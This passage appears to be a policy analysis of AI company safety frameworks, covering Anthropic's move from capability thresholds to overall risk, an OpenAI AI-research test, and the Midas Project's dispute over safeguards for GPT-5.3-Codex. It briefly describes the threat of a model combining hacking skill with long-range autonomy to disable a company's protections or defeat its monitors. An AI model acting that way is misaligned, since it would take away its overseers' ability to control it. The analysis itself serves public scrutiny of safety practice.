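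Asking employees whether a model could take over their work is more informative than running a benchmark. But employees have a stake in the release, and 16 people can easily overlook the same thing. A company could reduce both problems by asking outside researchers to use the model on real projects, or by measuring how much the model speeds up the company's own projects.

Anthropic had run into a similar difficulty by 2024, when it disclosed that it had run tests late and couldn't demonstrate the sixfold safety buffer. A pass-or-fail test can't measure how far a model is from a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic could still point to many tasks that its models failed, but by 2026 it had few such tasks left in AI research.

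Since February, Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model crosses particular thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes that model as the first Anthropic assessed this way. The new approach is a more honest way to handle mixed evidence, because a model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. But it also removes a clear point at which outsiders could expect the company to act, so it works well only if Anthropic says beforehand what level of overall risk would make it stop.

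OpenAI still uses thresholds for AI research. One of its tests contains 41 real faults that took its researchers hours or days to fix in internal experiments. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI judged this to be below the level that would suggest High capability, but a few more successes could make this test uninformative too.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when a company accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, people may disagree about what the company must then do. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required, and had therefore broken California's new law. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only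 for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The dispute comes from a table in the framework. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, one column requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The column beside it describes the risk that a model could disable OpenAI's other protections if it combined hacking skill "with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

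The Midas Project's reading follows the requirement as written. OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to defeat its monitors. But a company that wants a condition to limit a safety requirement should state that condition in the requirement.

OpenAI's reply also depends on ruling out long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories for which it is still developing tests. It therefore had reason to treat the autonomy result with caution. Instead, it removed a safeguard because it found that the model lacked this ability, even though it was already treating the model's hacking ability as High.
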